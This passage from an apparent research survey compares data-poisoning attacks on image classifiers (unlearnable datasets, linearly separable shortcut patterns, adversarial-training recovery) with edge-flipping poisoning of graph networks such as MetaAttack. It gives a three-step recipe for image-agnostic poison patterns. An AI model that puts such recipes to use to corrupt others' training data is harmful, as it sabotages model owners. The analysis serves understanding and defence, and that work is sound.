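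In an example with 10,000 fragile features, η = 0.02, and a standard deviation of 1 for every feature, the best classifier for each training distribution performs as follows on clean data.

| Training data | Wasserstein distance | Divergence | Accuracy on clean data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 98.7 |
| Fragile features moved in favour of the class | 0.04 | 8 | 98.4 |
| Fragile features moved against the class | 0.04 | 8 | 9.0 |

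The divergence is the one Li and colleagues use for graphs, applied to the features themselves. Neither this divergence nor the Wasserstein distance distinguishes a harmless attack from a highly damaging one, because neither measures the direction of the shift.

Tao and colleagues tried similar attacks on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most 8/255. The table gives the victim's accuracy on clean test images after ordinary and after adversarial training.

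| Alteration of the training images | Ordinary (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 85.2 |
| Towards another class, different for each image | 15.7 | 84.2 |
| Towards the image's own class, different for each image | 61.4 | 86.7 |
| Towards the image's own class, one pattern per class | 13.6 | 83.2 |
| Random, one pattern per class | 10.1 | 84.6 |

Adversarial training recovers most of the lost accuracy in every row, but it lowers accuracy on clean data by about nine points. Fowl and colleagues report a similar recovery, to 83.0%. Training with random noise gains only a few points in most cases. These results fit the theorem, but they don't show how the poison works, because the theorem covers every alteration within the limit.

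In the column for ordinary training, moving images towards another class does more harm than moving them towards their own, as in the example. But moving them towards their own class still causes a 33-point drop, whereas the corresponding change in the example never causes a drop of more than about 3.5 points, however many fragile features there are. Features from the wrong class also can't explain why a random pattern, which has nothing to do with cats or dogs, is among the most damaging alterations.

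### Patterns that are too easy to learn

A random pattern that appears on every image of a dog and on no other image predicts the label "dog" perfectly. A network that learns this pattern can fit the training data without learning what dogs look like, but the pattern is missing at test time. Yu and colleagues proposed that this kind of shortcut explains the whole family of attacks.

A linear model trained to predict images' labels from the alterations alone fitted between 91.5% and 100% of the alterations from several published attacks, compared with 49.9% of the clean images. One of these attacks alters images to reduce the training loss, the reverse of an evasion attack. All of the attacks produced patterns that a linear model can separate by class, although none of their designers had aimed for this.

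To find out whether such patterns are enough, Yu and colleagues made some without looking at any image:

1. Give each class its own corner of a high-dimensional cube, and draw random points around that corner.
2. Enlarge every coordinate of a point into a square patch of 8 by 8 pixels, so that the result has the shape of an image.
3. Scale the result down until people can't see it, and add it to a training image of that class.

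Networks trained on these images got 13.5% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images right. The patterns take under three seconds to make, compared with about an hour for the optimised attacks. Without the patches, the random cropping and flipping normally used in training was enough to keep accuracy high.

These shortcuts are therefore sufficient for the attack, but they don't explain every result. A network that relies on a pattern should guess when the pattern is missing, with an accuracy of around 10%. Fowl and colleagues' network did worse than that and systematically confused particular classes, which fits better with it having learned features from the wrong class. Their attack was also the most damaging in Yu and colleagues' comparison, even though the alterations from its untargeted version were the hardest to separate with a linear model.

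*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) challenged the claim that linear separability is necessary by showing that unlearnable datasets can be built from perturbations that a linear model can't separate. It also found that networks trained on unlearnable datasets often still learn features that generalise to clean images, even when their test accuracy is low. This suggests that the poison harms the network's use of its features more than the features themselves.

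The same paper introduced Orthogonal Projection, which gets around the protection when each class in a dataset has its own linearly separable pattern. The method recovers these patterns from the altered data, and a network can then learn from the dataset. This supports the shortcut explanation, but only for attacks that use such patterns.

### How far the comparison with graphs goes

The attacks differ so much in what they permit that a common percentage means little.

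| Attack | Permitted change | Budget | Attacker's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, SVM | Add points with chosen labels | 1 point to 100 | Training data and learning algorithm |
| Suya and colleagues, linear models | Add points with chosen labels | 3% of the training data | Training data and learning algorithm |
| Fowl and colleagues, image networks | Alter pixels slightly, keep labels | All training images | A network trained on clean data |
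| MetaAttack, GCN | Flip edges, keep features and labels | 5% of the edges | Graph, features and training labels |

MetaAttack reaches most of the labelled examples with a 5% budget. Its 253 flips on Cora change slightly more than one link per training node, according to Zhan and Pei's counts. If the flips fell on the training nodes at random, about two thirds of these nodes would gain or lose a neighbour. In this respect the attack is closer to altering most of an image dataset than to altering 5% of it. Only about 80 training nodes would be untouched, whereas the victim in the image experiments recovered with the help of 5,000 clean pictures.

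The image attack uses a frozen network and still works on new networks with other architectures, while the graph attack, PGD with cross-entropy, has no effect on a retrained GCN on Cora. The image attack changes the examples the victim will learn from, and different networks learn the same features from them. When the graph attack's loss includes unlabelled nodes, it makes most of its changes where the new model learns little.

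Poisoning images is not comparable to poisoning graphs at test time. A poisoned image classifier is tested on clean images, so the mismatch between training and test data is complete if the attacker has altered the whole training set. MetaAttack can also change the test nodes' own links, whereas an attack on a training set of images cannot change the test images.

The same difference affects adversarial training. The theorem of Tao and colleagues bounds the error on clean data, which is what the owner of an image classifier needs, but the owner of a poisoned graph needs correct predictions on the altered graph. The theorem also relies on each clean example lying close to its poisoned version, and on a graph a single new neighbour can change the average of a small neighbourhood a lot.
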